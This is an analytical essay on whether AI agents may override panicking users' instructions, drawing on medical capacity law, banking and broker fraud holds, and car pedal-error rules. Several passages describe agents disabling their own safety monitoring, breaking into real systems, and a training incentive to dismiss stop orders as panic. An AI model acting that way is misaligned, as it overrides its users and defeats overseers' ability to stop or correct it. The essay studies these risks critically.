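Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study a user with limited reasoning, who may choose almost at random between options that seem about equally good. They confirm that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the user wants. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) again finds that a machine has less reason to defer to someone it considers irrational. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists three things that can weaken deference: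 an irrational human, an overconfident machine, and another source of the same information.

The result about sharing information suggests that the heart patient's imagined agent, at three in the morning, could start by telling him when the surgical team starts, what he said when he agreed to the operation, and whether he could get the slot back. It would do this before holding or sending the cancellation. But Garber and colleagues assume that the user is rational and that asking him has no downside. A man who is hyperventilating may not take in any of this information, and asking him uses up time before the operation.

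## What may banks, brokers and machines already do with a frightened or confused instruction?

An AI agent that correctly recognised panic would still need legal authority to override its user's instruction. Doctors may override a patient's instruction in limited circumstances. Banks and brokers may delay some transactions, and some new cars may ignore a press of the accelerator. Most of these powers do not depend on whether the person is afraid.

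### When doctors may act without consent

The House of Lords explained the common-law power in Re F (1989), a case about sterilising a woman with a severe mental disability. Lord Goff based it on necessity, which applies when it is impracticable to communicate with the person being helped and the action is one that a reasonable person would take in that person's best interests. One of his examples was dragging someone out of the path of a car.

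Lord Goff excluded officious help from the principle of necessity. Necessity does not protect someone who steps in when a more suitable person is available and willing, or who goes against the known wishes of a person capable of rationally forming them. The rule works best for an unconscious patient. A panicking user who is typing messages is communicating, so anyone relying on necessity would have to show that fear had left the user unable to decide.

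According to the Legal Action Group (LAG), judge-made rules like this one governed most treatment of people without capacity until the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, most of which took effect in October 2007. Section 5 of the Act now protects people who provide care or treatment. Before acting, they must take reasonable steps to establish whether the person lacks capacity in the matter. When they act, they must reasonably believe that the person lacks it and that the act is in the person's best interests. The law then treats their liability as if the person had been able to consent and had consented. They can still be liable for negligence.

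The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* list battery, false imprisonment and breach of confidence among the claims that section 5 can block. So section 5 might protect a carer who tells a patient's daughter something private, as well as a doctor who gives an injection.

Section 6 adds two conditions for restraint, which includes threatening force against someone who resists. The carer must reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and the restraint must be proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is. Neither section lets a doctor give treatment that the patient has validly refused in an advance decision.

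The protection depends on what the carer did to find out. In a case decided in 2013, a severely autistic boy of 16 had stood fully clothed beside a swimming pool for about half an hour, fixated on the water. Metropolitan Police officers approached and touched him, and he jumped in. They pulled him out and put him in handcuffs and leg restraints. The Court of Appeal ruled against the police because the officers had not properly consulted his carers, who were at the pool and knew how to handle him.

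Section 5 would be of little use for an AI agent's actions. It protects "a person", which software is not, so the company running the agent would have to claim the protection. But probably nobody at the company would have known about the user's message or formed a reasonable belief about the user's capacity. Selling shares or cancelling a booking would also hardly count as care or treatment, which the section requires.

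### Where an ordinary agent's authority comes from

A human agent, such as a broker or solicitor, gets their authority from the client. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law, requires an agent to follow the client's lawful instructions. An agent who thinks an instruction is foolish may argue or resign, but may not do the opposite. The client can also withdraw the agent's authority at almost any time, even if their contract says otherwise, though the client may then owe damages. A client who says "stop trading" therefore ends a human broker's authority to trade as soon as the broker has notice of it.

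At common law, an agent tends to lose authority when its client can no longer decide, whereas a doctor gains it. This is because an agent cannot have more power to act for a client than the client has. In Yonge v Toynbee (1910), solicitors went on defending a lawsuit without knowing that their client had become insane. The Court of Appeal made them pay the other side's costs, because they had claimed an authority they no longer had.

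Later English law is less strict about the contract between solicitor and client. In Blankley (2015), a woman with a brain injury had regained capacity and then lost it again. The Court of Appeal held that her agreement with her solicitors survived, although they could not take instructions from her while she lacked capacity and needed someone else with authority to give them.

The American rule is more practical for short episodes. Under the *Restatement*, a client's loss of capacity ends an agent's authority only when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the client incapable. A panic attack would meet neither condition, so the agent would keep the authority it had but gain no more.

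Suppose the heart patient's agent concludes at three in the morning that he lacks the capacity to decide about his operation. It then has reason to doubt his instruction to cancel and, in England, reason to doubt that it may write to the hospital on his behalf at all. Doing nothing needs no authority, so the agent could justify waiting more easily than confirming that he will attend.

Older law made an exception for emergencies. A ship's master could sell rotting cargo if he could not reach its owner, the sale was necessary, and he acted honestly in the owner's interests. An AI agent can nearly always reach its user, and in the cases that matter here the user has just sent it a message.

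Clients can avoid the problem by granting, in advance, a power of attorney that continues after they lose capacity, called a durable power in the United States and a lasting power in England. In England, the attorney must be an adult or, for money matters only, a trust corporation, so software cannot be one. The attorney also may not overrule someone who can still decide, so even a valid power would not settle whether the user had panicked.

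Strictly speaking, an AI agent is not an agent in law. A comment in the 2006 *Restatement* treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, nevertheless uses agency law to identify problems with AI agents, such as how much discretion to give them. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of monitoring and incentives will work on systems that act very fast and for reasons nobody can interpret. For override, the comparison is useful mainly as a warning. If a client's incapacity does not give a solicitor new powers, a software company needs another source for its power to override a user, such as terms the user accepted while calm.

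### A bank and a deceived customer

Fraudsters often rely on fear and hurry. In *Philipp v Barclays*, fraudsters convinced Fiona Philipp that her money was at risk and that she had to move it urgently to "safe accounts". Guildhall Chambers' *Philipp v Barclays Bank plc [2023] UKSC 25* (2023) describes two payments to the United Arab Emirates, totalling £700,000. A police officer had visited Mrs Philipp and her husband at home and warned them about the fraud. Mrs Philipp still went to a Barclays branch and authorised a transfer, according to Wedlake Bell's *Quincecare Duty Redefined* (2023).

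She sued the bank, arguing that it should have protected her from her own instructions. Her lawyers relied on a 1992 case called Quincecare. Linklaters' *The Supreme Court refuses to extend Quincecare duty of care* explains that, under that line of cases, a bank must not carry out an instruction from a customer's agent if it reasonably believes the agent is defrauding the customer.

The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument in 2023. DLA Piper's *Quincecare Duty Recast by the Supreme Court* (2023) quotes Lord Leggatt as saying that a bank's basic duty to make the payments its customer orders is "strict". He added that the wisdom of a payment is not the bank's concern. Maitland Chambers' *The Supreme Court hand down a landmark judgment* notes that he saw the Quincecare rule as ordinary agency law. A director who is stealing from a company has no authority to order the payment,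 so the bank should not make it. Mrs Philipp did have authority over her own account, and the instruction was still hers even though the fraudsters had lied to her about why she should send the money.

This rule strongly favours obedience, but it has two limits. Lord Leggatt said that a bank must use reasonable care when an instruction is unclear or leaves it a choice about how to proceed, so a bank that receives a garbled message from a frightened customer should ask what the customer means. According to Travers Smith, the court also let Mrs Philipp pursue a claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recover the money after the fraud was discovered. A bank that had to obey an instruction may therefore still have a duty to help the customer recover the money.

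The case was about deception, and the courts did not have to decide whether fear had taken away Mrs Philipp's capacity. By contrast, if a bank knows that its customer lacks capacity, its authority to pay is in doubt. But Lord Leggatt's reasoning would apply to most frightened customers, since nearly all of them can still make decisions. He also thought that Parliament and regulators should decide who bears the losses from this kind of fraud.

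### The British power to delay a payment

Parliament had already enabled regulators to make banks reimburse many victims, and the government then gave banks more time to investigate. Banks normally have to complete payments within the UK by the end of the next business day, but under regulations in force since 30 October 2024, they may delay a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order.

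To delay a payment, the bank must have reasonable grounds, by the end of the next business day, to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. It may use the extra time only to contact the customer or somebody else, such as the police, before deciding whether to pay. It must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and what they can do to help, unless telling them would be unlawful. It must also cover any interest or charges the delay causes the customer.

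That last duty is an unusually good safeguard. As in the previous section's worked example, most of the customers a bank delays may have meant what they said. If the bank has to pay for some of the harm to these customers, it has a reason to delay fewer of them. But the duty does not cover every loss. A customer who loses a house because the deposit arrived three days late may have lost far more than interest.

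The power covers only sterling payments within the UK, so it would not have applied to Mrs Philipp's. It also would not apply to someone who empties a savings account after reading a terrifying news story. That customer may be as frightened as Mrs Philipp was, but no third party has deceived them.

### American brokers and the temporary hold

American brokers work under a more detailed rule. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private regulator supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), lets them delay transactions for customers who are "specified adults". These are people aged 65 or over, and younger adults who the broker reasonably believes cannot protect their own interests because of a mental or physical impairment.

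FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-11* introduced the rule, Rule 2165, for money or securities leaving an account. The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change To Amend Rule 2165* (2022) extended it to trades. The broker must reasonably believe that someone has financially exploited the customer, is doing so, or has tried or will try to. A payment that matches a well-known lottery scam might justify that belief.

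FINRA's *Attachment A* (2022) requires a broker that places a hold to start an internal review immediately. Within two business days, the broker must explain the hold to everyone authorised to use the account and to the customer's trusted contact, a person the customer has named in advance. It need not tell anyone it suspects of the exploitation. The hold lasts up to 15 business days. The broker may add 10 if its review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state regulator, another competent agency or a court. The maximum is 55 business days, or 11 weeks, unless an authority extends it. The broker must record the reasons for the hold and the name of the employee who authorised it.

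Brokers may use this power but do not have to. FINRA will not treat a proper hold as a breach of certain of its rules, but that does not by itself stop a customer from suing.

The rule covers everyone over 65, so it partly resembles the status test that English capacity law rejects, though age alone never justifies a hold. A perfectly capable customer of 66 could still wait 11 weeks for her money because of a suspicion, while the rule would not allow a hold on an equally capable customer of 64.

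FINRA has proposed to change this. FINRA's *Attachment A* (2026), a January draft, included a new Rule 2166 that would allow a delay of up to five business days for customers aged 18 or older when the broker reasonably believes there is fraud. In August, FINRA (2026) asked the SEC to approve a longer delay of 10 business days and to raise the maximum hold under Rule 2165 from 55 to 145 business days, or 29 weeks. A broker could use the extra time under Rule 2165 only if it kept asking the authorities about the case, had no reply and still believed that the exploitation was real.

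InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026) reports that FINRA thinks a 10-business-day hold would give brokers time to investigate, reach the customer and perhaps meet in person. In the same article, officials who protect vulnerable adults say some exploitation cases take more than a year. Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, supports intervention but objects to "months-long freezes" for investors who have done nothing wrong. PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, wants brokers to have a clearer duty to delay payments when they suspect fraud.

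Iacovella's worry is more convincing for the 145-day hold than for the 10-day one. Under the longer hold, a customer could lose access to money for months because an agency had not replied. A duty to delay would also encourage brokers to hold legitimate transactions more often, since they would face blame mainly for the frauds they let through. Comments on the proposals were due by 30 September, and FINRA's *Notices* listed no adoption of either change by the end of November.

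Under the January draft, brokers who restrict a whole account under Rule 2165 would also have to let ordinary transactions through, such as regular bill payments, or lose the rule's protection. Capacity law is similarly narrow. Mr Justice Holman, for example, left the expectant mother free to choose her anaesthetic.

A broker can also limit the losses a delay causes by choosing which step to delay. Suppose a customer asks to sell $100,000 of shares and wire the cash to a stranger. If the broker delays the sale for 10 business days and the market falls 8%, the customer loses $8,000 even if there was no fraud. Selling the shares immediately and delaying only the wire avoids that loss and still keeps the money from a thief.

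A practical weakness of trusted contacts is that only 42% of investors have named one, according to a 2024 survey cited by InvestmentNews. Nearly half of the rest said they would if asked.

Congress has passed a bill that would give mutual funds a similar power. Almazora (2026), in *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions*, reports that the Senate approved the Financial Exploitation Prevention Act on 18 November, after the House had passed it by 414 votes to 2. The bill was still awaiting the president's signature the next day. Funds that opt in could delay paying out for 15 business days, plus 10 more if they confirm exploitation. Like Rule 2165, the bill covers people aged 65 or over and adults whose impairments leave them unable to protect themselves.

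None of these powers would help a broker whose customer phones during a crash and shouts "sell everything". Rule 2165 requires exploitation, and the January draft of Rule 2166 defines fraud as a deceptive scheme by a third party. This limit is sensible for brokers, who can compare a payment with known scams or investigate its recipient but have no comparable way to check whether a customer is too frightened to think. The holds are also far too long for panic, since they allow time for an investigation, whereas MB needed about twelve hours to calm down.

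### Cars that ignore the accelerator

A driver who means to brake sometimes presses the accelerator, and may then panic and press harder. In Japan, older drivers are eight times more likely than others to make this mistake, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*. Regulation 175, which the United Nations (2024) lists under "Acceleration Control for Pedal Error", sets common standards for systems that detect an object just ahead of or behind the car and limit its acceleration. It came into force on 23 June 2025.

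Japan's transport ministry will require these systems on new domestic automatic cars from September 2028. In the basic test it describes, the car stands 1 metre from an obstacle, and then 1.5 metres, and the driver presses the accelerator all the way down. The car passes if it avoids the obstacle, or if it hits it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% slower than it would have been going without the obstacle.

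These conditions are narrow. A car can pass by softening a collision from a standstill, so a pass is no evidence of how it would respond if the driver pressed the wrong pedal at 50 km/h. A separate international test method, BSI's *Road vehicles test method to evaluate the performance of acceleration control*, also covers only light vehicles accelerating in a straight line. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Entry into force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 11 January 2026 added scenarios to the UN regulation and extended it to light goods vehicles.

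A car can act on so little evidence because hardly anyone wants to accelerate hard into a wall a metre away. If 99 in 100 people who do it have made a mistake, intervening will usually be right, even with no information about the driver's state of mind. Surgery is different because many people who refuse it do so deliberately. A mistaken intervention by the car also usually does little harm, since a driver who did want to move forward loses a few seconds and can still brake, steer or back away.

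Occasionally the mistake would be serious. A driver trapped on a railway crossing may need to push through the barrier before a train arrives. The driver therefore needs a way to insist that is simple enough to use while terrified. But if pressing the accelerator harder is enough, a driver who has mistaken it for the brake will do the same. A deliberate action, such as releasing the pedal and pressing it again, would distinguish the two drivers better, though a panicking driver might also pump the pedal.

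### How the rules compare

| Rule | Trigger | Permitted act | Duration | Notice | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental Capacity Act, sections 5 and 6 | Reasonable belief that the person lacks capacity and the act is in their best interests | Care or treatment; restraint if necessary and proportionate | No fixed limit, but only while the person lacks capacity | No fixed notice; carers consult people close to the person where practicable | Court of Protection, if there is a dispute |
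| Ordinary agency law | Client's lawful instruction | Obey, advise or resign | Until the client withdraws authority or it lapses | Agent keeps the client informed | Courts, afterwards |
| Philipp v Barclays | Customer's clear instruction | Pay promptly | No delay | None | Courts, afterwards |
| UK payment delay | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone else | Delay a payment | Up to the end of the fourth business day after the order | Customer, by the end of the next business day | Bank's inquiries |
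| FINRA Rule 2165 | Reasonable belief that someone is exploiting a specified adult | Delay a payment or trade | 15 business days, up to 55 | Account holders and trusted contact, within two business days | Immediate internal review; outside report for the last 30 days |
| Proposed FINRA Rule 2166 | Reasonable belief in a fraud on any adult | Delay a payment or trade | Up to 10 business days | Same as Rule 2165, in the January draft | Written procedures and records |
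| UN Regulation 175 | Hard press of the accelerator near an obstacle | Limit acceleration | Moments | None beforehand | Approval tests before sale |

Section 5 is the only rule in the table that lets anyone act because a person cannot decide, and it permits the strongest action. It also has stricter conditions, since a carer must look into the person's capacity and best interests before acting. Banks and brokers can skip that inquiry because they only delay instructions, and because their evidence concerns a third party.

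The financial holds all apply to instructions to act, and they leave the customer's money where it was. A bank that suspects fraud may not move a customer's savings somewhere it considers safer, and a broker may not use Rule 2165 to keep trading for a customer who has told it to stop.

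## Should AI agents have this power at all?

How an AI agent treats a frightened user depends mostly on the rules its developer has written. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have published theirs, and none of these rules includes a test for whether a user is too frightened to be obeyed.

### What the developers' rules say

The 27 October version of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), tells models to obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into a specific category that calls for refusal or a "safe completion", which roughly means helping only as far as is safe. Its examples of harmful requests include instructions for self-harm and help with violence. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, adds that an agent filling in details for itself should carefully control its real-world side effects.

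An agent that refuses to help with violence is overriding the user, but it would refuse a calm user as well as a terrified one. A request to cancel an operation is not a harmful kind of request, so a model following the Model Spec would normally send the heart patient's message at three in the morning, perhaps after checking that he meant it.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, leaves more to the model's judgment. It asks Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing but also to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants help with something legal that endangers only the user, Claude should generally lean towards letting them choose. Claude may object or decline, but it may not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist shutdown. When someone's life is at risk, Claude should at least give basic safety information or point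 the user to emergency services.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the models may not resist correction or shutdown by authorised people, and that the code takes priority over users' preferences. The models must also keep to their assigned task, and any AI system they delegate work to must comply with shutdown. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft planned six weeks of public consultation and intends to use a revised code to guide its models from 2027.

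The ban on widening a task would make it hard to justify overriding a panicking user. An agent asked to manage a user's calendar takes on a new goal if it starts protecting the user from fear. The shutdown rule is less reassuring for users than it sounds, because it protects "authorised" people. A company that offers an agent to customers could authorise only its own staff to shut it down, so customers might not be able to stop it.

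### How assistants treat people's decisions

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on 3,000 simulated requests. The tests covered six behaviours that help people stay in charge of their own lives, such as asking clarifying questions. Another language model marked each answer out of ten, deducting points for listed faults. The models' support for users' agency was low to moderate overall and varied a lot between developers.

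In one group of tests, the user asks the model to make an important decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the answer. In early trials the models consistently left such decisions to the user, so the researchers made the tests harder by adding reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress.

In another group, the user cares about something odd, such as palindromes, and has to choose between that and a conventional benefit, such as money. A good answer accepts the odd value rather than steering the user towards the money. Anthropic's models scored highest overall across the six behaviours but lowest on this one.

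That weakness could matter for frightened users, because a considered refusal based on fear can look just as odd to an outsider. JH, the autistic man who refused hospital tests, would rather have risked death than feel violated. An assistant that steers people away from palindromes and towards money might also steer someone like JH towards the hospital. But the benchmark tests only what chatbots write, so it can't show what the same models would do if they could send messages or move money.

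Some users hand over decisions without being steered to do so. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for whether they could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgments that were not really their own, or acting against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. In about 1 in 300, or roughly 5,000 conversations, there were signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

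Some users asked the AI for the exact wording of romantic messages, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and seem to have sent the messages almost unchanged. Others called the AI "Master" or something similar and asked its permission for basic decisions, including some about money and physical safety. A few regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because the researchers could rarely see what people did afterwards.

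Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, so developers can't rely on ratings to tell whether an agent is taking over too much. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that substitutes its own values for the user's risks disempowering the user, even if it means well. They also point out that deferring to someone else is not always a problem. The heart patient might sensibly ask his agent, on a calm afternoon, to hold any cancellation he sends at night.

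### The case for never overriding

The simplest policy is for an agent to do what its user says, except when it would refuse that kind of request from anyone. It could still ask whether the user is sure, or remind him of what he said last week. But if he repeated the instruction, the agent would carry it out at once.

The main reason for this policy is that agents are bad at recognising panic. In the earlier worked example, about 85% of the detector's flags were wrong. Obedience is also predictable. If users can't be sure that the agent has sent a message, they have to keep checking. People whose agents second-guessed them would probably also learn to hide their feelings. After two or three holds, a frightened user might write in calm sentences, and the agent would lose the weak evidence it had.

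An agent that obeys a panicking user can do serious harm, though. Suppose a man has waited months for a bypass and panics at three in the morning. His agent cancels the operation immediately, and the hospital's booking software gives his place to somebody else within a minute. By six he is calm and wants the operation, but the next free date is seven weeks away. If each week of waiting carries a 0.5% risk of a fatal heart attack (an invented figure), the cancellation has exposed him to a risk of about 3.5%.

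Without an agent, he would probably have had to wait until the hospital's office opened at eight. That delay would have protected him without anyone judging his state of mind. An agent that obeys instantly removes the delay, so even strict obedience changes what happens to frightened people. Holding the message until eight would restore that delay, so it is hard to call this a serious intrusion.

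The same argument doesn't justify delaying things that people could always do quickly, such as hanging up a phone or leaving a shop.

### The case for holding or alerting

A more moderate policy would let an agent briefly hold an instruction or alert someone, but never act against the user. Its main advantage is that a mistaken hold usually does little harm. In the worked example, holding was the best choice even when the agent was far from sure that the user was panicking.

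A hold has to end with the agent doing what the user asked. If the agent could renew it every time the user still sounded frightened, someone with a lifelong phobia would never get the message sent, and the hold would amount to a refusal. The user also needs to know about the hold, so that he can ring the hospital himself if he can't wait.

Alerting someone is riskier than placing a hold. Suppose a woman cancels a family holiday in the middle of the night, in short and frantic messages, because she is about to leave a violent husband. She is frightened for a good reason and is thinking clearly, but an agent that mistakes this for panic and tells her husband could put her life in danger. A hold might cost her a cancellation fee, but an alert to her husband can't be undone. An agent should therefore contact only someone the user has chosen in advance, as brokers let their customers do, and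 should let the user change that choice privately.

### The case for acting in an emergency

A third policy would also let an agent act against its user in narrow emergencies. Its defenders could cite Lord Goff's example of dragging someone out of the path of a car, where nobody would want the rescuer to ask permission first.

Suppose a woman with severe asthma is alone at home, as Catherine Shine might have been in 1992. She tells her agent not to call an ambulance because hospitals terrify her, and then she stops replying. If the agent does nothing, she may die because of a refusal she made in terror. But if she was able to decide when she refused, the agent should still respect her refusal after she loses consciousness, as an American doctor must.

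The agent can't tell which of these is true, but an ambulance crew might. They can examine her and call a doctor, and she can refuse again if she comes round. In most emergencies, the best thing an agent can do is get a person to the scene, which is a kind of alert. The moderate policy could make an exception for danger to life and allow this alert even when the user has named no contact. Doing so would still override her, and it would wrong her if she had thought her refusal through.

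The emergency policy goes further only when the agent itself does something the user has refused. Unlocking the front door for the ambulance crew might be justified, because the crew could then find out in person what she wants. Confirming the heart patient's operation would not be justified, because a phone call from a human could address any danger in the next few minutes.

Some machines have to act before anyone could make a phone call. In those cases, a fixed rule seems safer than an AI agent's opinion about its user, because engineers can test the rule before sale. A car that overrides the accelerator follows a rule of this kind.

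### Why an agent is not like a doctor

Doctors sometimes have the power to treat a patient who is refusing, which raises the question of whether a capable AI agent should have a similar power. One difference is that the doctor is with the patient, and can give a sedative or swap the needle for a mask and then ask again.

Not being in the room also makes an agent less coercive. It can't physically restrain anyone, and the heart patient can ignore it and ring the hospital. This protection disappears if the agent is the only practical way to do something, such as when the hospital takes cancellations only through an app that the agent controls. An agent should have less power to delay an instruction when its user has no other way to carry it out.

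Doctors also answer personally for what they do, so they have something to lose by getting the judgment wrong. Dr Vega was still a defendant nine years after he treated Catherine Shine, and a doctor who mistreats patients can lose the right to practise. These threats don't always make doctors respect refusals, because a doctor may be more afraid of being blamed for a death.

An agent has nothing like that to lose, so any pressure has to fall on the company behind it. The threat of a lawsuit may be enough when someone dies, but hardly anyone will sue over a message that went out five hours late. Without some other penalty, companies could impose many unjustified holds at little cost. A duty to compensate users, like the one British banks have when they delay payments, would make AI companies more careful.

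MB's doctors also had a court decide whether she could refuse. The hearings were hurried, but MB had a barrister. An agent acting at three in the morning would both give the evidence and decide on it, and its user would have nobody to argue for her. This is a strong objection to letting the agent act in an emergency, but a much weaker one to a hold, which leaves time for a person to review the case.

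The company that runs an agent may also profit when the agent overrides a user. Doctors have financial interests too, since many earn more if they operate, but a company can build its interest into every decision its agent makes. A broker that earns a fee on each trade would benefit from an agent that treated "stop trading" as a sign of panic. A gym would benefit from an agent that held "cancel my membership" until the customer calmed down, because the customer might then forget to cancel. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits to optimising answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does them no good. This promise is worthwhile, but it is weak protection because OpenAI would profit from breaking it. A firmer rule would bar an agent from delaying an instruction whenever the delay makes money for the company that runs it.

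The last difference is scale. A psychiatrist who often mistakes anger for panic may wrong a few dozen patients, and a colleague may notice. A model with the same fault would make the same mistake wherever people used it. At the error rates in the worked example, the detector would wrongly flag 495,000 considered refusals out of 10 million refusals in total. The mistakes would probably keep affecting the same sorts of people, such as those who write bluntly or in a second language.

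Agents that all behave the same way can also cause harm that no single agent would. Suppose share prices crash one evening and a million users, each with $20,000 in shares, tell their agents to sell everything. Holding the order until the next morning could be sensible for one user, but if every agent does it, $20 billion of sales could reach the market together and prices might fall further.

One advantage of scale is that a company can correct a fault in its model for everyone in days, whereas nobody can retrain every doctor that quickly. But the company has to find the fault first, and a user whose agent has wrongly held her message may never report it.

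### A reason to see panic everywhere

The strongest objection to letting agents discount panicked orders is that it would give them a reason to conclude that users are panicking whenever they are told to stop. An agent normally has a task to finish, and an order to stop prevents it from finishing. If it may ignore orders given in panic, it can carry on by concluding that the user is panicking.

Training alone may cause this, even if the agent doesn't want anything in a human sense. Suppose that during training 1,000 users tell an agent to stop partway through a task, and only 10 of them are panicking. An agent that always stops finishes none of the tasks. Another agent correctly ignores the 10 panicked orders but also mistakes 100 of the 990 considered orders for panic, so it finishes 110 tasks. If the training rewards finished tasks, it will favour the second agent.

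A developer could penalise the 100 mistakes only after identifying them. Psychiatrists who can spend hours with one patient still disagree about capacity, and nobody has a large collection of messages reliably labelled as panicked or considered. Even without such training, a confident machine in the off-switch game has less reason to defer to a user who makes mistakes.

Disclosures by two AI companies in 2026 make the worry more concrete. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they discounted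 evidence that the systems were real.

None of these cases involved a frightened user, but OpenAI's agents misjudged what they were allowed to do, and Anthropic's misjudged the situation they were in. An agent that overrides a panicking user has to get both right, because it must judge whether she is panicking and whether that entitles it to disobey. Anthropic concluded that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly, and OpenAI thought its agents might simply have been too persistent. A persistent agent would be especially prone to dismiss an order to stop as panic.

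These cases show that capable agents can misread permission in a way that helps them finish a task. We can't use them to estimate how often agents go wrong, because they are failures that companies disclosed. Security tests are also very different from managing someone's calendar.

### Exempting orders to stop

The obvious reply is to exempt orders to stop. An agent might be allowed to delay acting on "cancel the operation" but would have to obey "stop trading" or a shutdown command, however frightened the user sounded. The agent would then gain nothing by deciding that a user who says "stop" is panicking, because it would have to stop either way.

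This also fits the medical cases. Dr Greco stopped the angiogram when Giovanna Ciarlariello told him to, without first deciding whether she was thinking clearly.

The exemption needs a definition that an agent can't reinterpret to suit itself. If the agent decides which messages count as orders to stop, it could classify an inconvenient one as something else. "I can't do this any more" might be an order to stop or only a complaint. If the agent is unsure, it should pause first and then ask, as the Canadian Supreme Court expected of doctors.

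The need to stop safely is another possible loophole. An agent that has sold one investment but not yet bought its replacement might claim that it has to finish the purchase. Usually it can instead place no more orders, tell the user what it has and hasn't done, and let her choose what to do next. Where a machine does need a few more steps to stop safely, its developer should list them in advance, because an agent that may decide for itself when stopping is safe regains much of the discretion that the exemption took away.

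The exemption also doesn't help with instructions to act. An agent whose task is to get the heart patient to his operation still has a reason to interpret his cancellation as panic. If the agent can only delay the cancellation and must then automatically carry it out, the damage is limited, because a false finding of panic gains it a few hours at most. If it could refuse the cancellation outright, or confirm the operation, a false finding would get it everything it was trying to achieve. This is perhaps the best argument for preferring the moderate policy to the emergency one.

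The exemption will sometimes cause serious harm. The woman with asthma might say "stop" while her agent is on the phone to the ambulance service, and the agent would have to end the call, even if she was too terrified to think and could die as a result. If a developer added an exception for calls like that one, the agent would have to decide, in the few seconds after a frightened person told it to stop, whether she meant it, which is the judgment it is least able to make.

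## Which procedures and safeguards would carry over?

Doctors can sometimes avoid a rushed judgment about a frightened patient by deciding what to do while the patient is calm, and English courts occasionally help them do this.

### Planning before the fear starts

A contingent declaration is an advance court ruling on what doctors may lawfully do if a patient loses capacity. It means doctors don't have to find a judge during an emergency. *Anticipating issues with capacitous pregnant women* (Fovargue, 2020) describes two such rulings from 2019.

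In United Lincolnshire v CD, a woman with paranoid schizophrenia was 35 weeks pregnant. So much fluid had built up around her baby that the umbilical cord might come out first, which would leave doctors about 15 minutes to deliver the baby alive. Assessors found in mid-May that she lacked capacity to decide about the birth, but twelve days later a psychiatrist found that she had it. Mr Justice Francis declared that, if she lost capacity in labour, staff could follow a plan that kept a caesarean as a last resort and allowed minimal restraint. The plan mostly matched her stated wish for a vaginal birth or, failing that, a caesarean under general anaesthetic.

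GSTT v R, discussed earlier, was a harder case. R had bipolar disorder and was a day short of 40 weeks pregnant. Everyone agreed she had capacity. She had said that a caesarean was "the last thing she would want", but Mr Justice Hayden still declared one lawful if she lost capacity and needed it. Nobody represented her at the hearing. Nine days later she co-operated throughout her labour and gave birth naturally, as she had always said she would.

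*Contingencies, capacity and Caesarean sections*, published by Mental Capacity Law and Policy, quotes Hayden as saying that such a declaration makes treatment lawful "when and only when" the patient loses capacity. Someone on the ward therefore still has to decide whether she has lost it.

Judges have refused declarations when the risk seemed too low or the trigger too vague. *Anticipatory declarations and obstetrics* (Butler-Cole, 2023) describes the case of T, a woman with only a "small risk" of losing capacity. The court suggested that she write down her wishes and that doctors rely on their emergency powers if necessary. But the paper also quotes a 2021 ruling in which the Court of Appeal doubted that those powers cover treatment a patient with capacity has foreseen and refused. The same reasoning should apply to agents. If a user and an agent discussed a possible cancellation weeks ago,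 the agent can hardly treat it as an unforeseen emergency when it comes.

In another case, the judge suggested that there should be a "real risk" of losing capacity, based on credible evidence about that particular person. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Contingency planning and the Court of Protection* says the woman, SR, wanted a caesarean and her doctors agreed. The judge allowed restraint if she lost capacity. SR had some panic attacks on the day, but the operation went ahead as planned under a spinal anaesthetic.

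The courts have disagreed about whether they may make these declarations. In *Somerset NHS Foundation Trust v Amira* (2023), Mr Justice Mostyn said that the court had no such power over someone who currently has capacity, though his comments did not bind other judges. *Darlington Borough Council v AW & Ors* (2025), a Court of Protection judgment, follows a 2024 ruling that the power exists. It also shows when judges are willing to use it. They granted a declaration for a man whose carers could clearly tell when he was losing capacity, but refused one for a woman whose carers would have struggled to tell. They also refused one for AW, an 18-year-old with autism and post-traumatic stress. An expert had called AW's episodes predictable, but after he gave evidence all the parties agreed that the circumstances were not clear enough.

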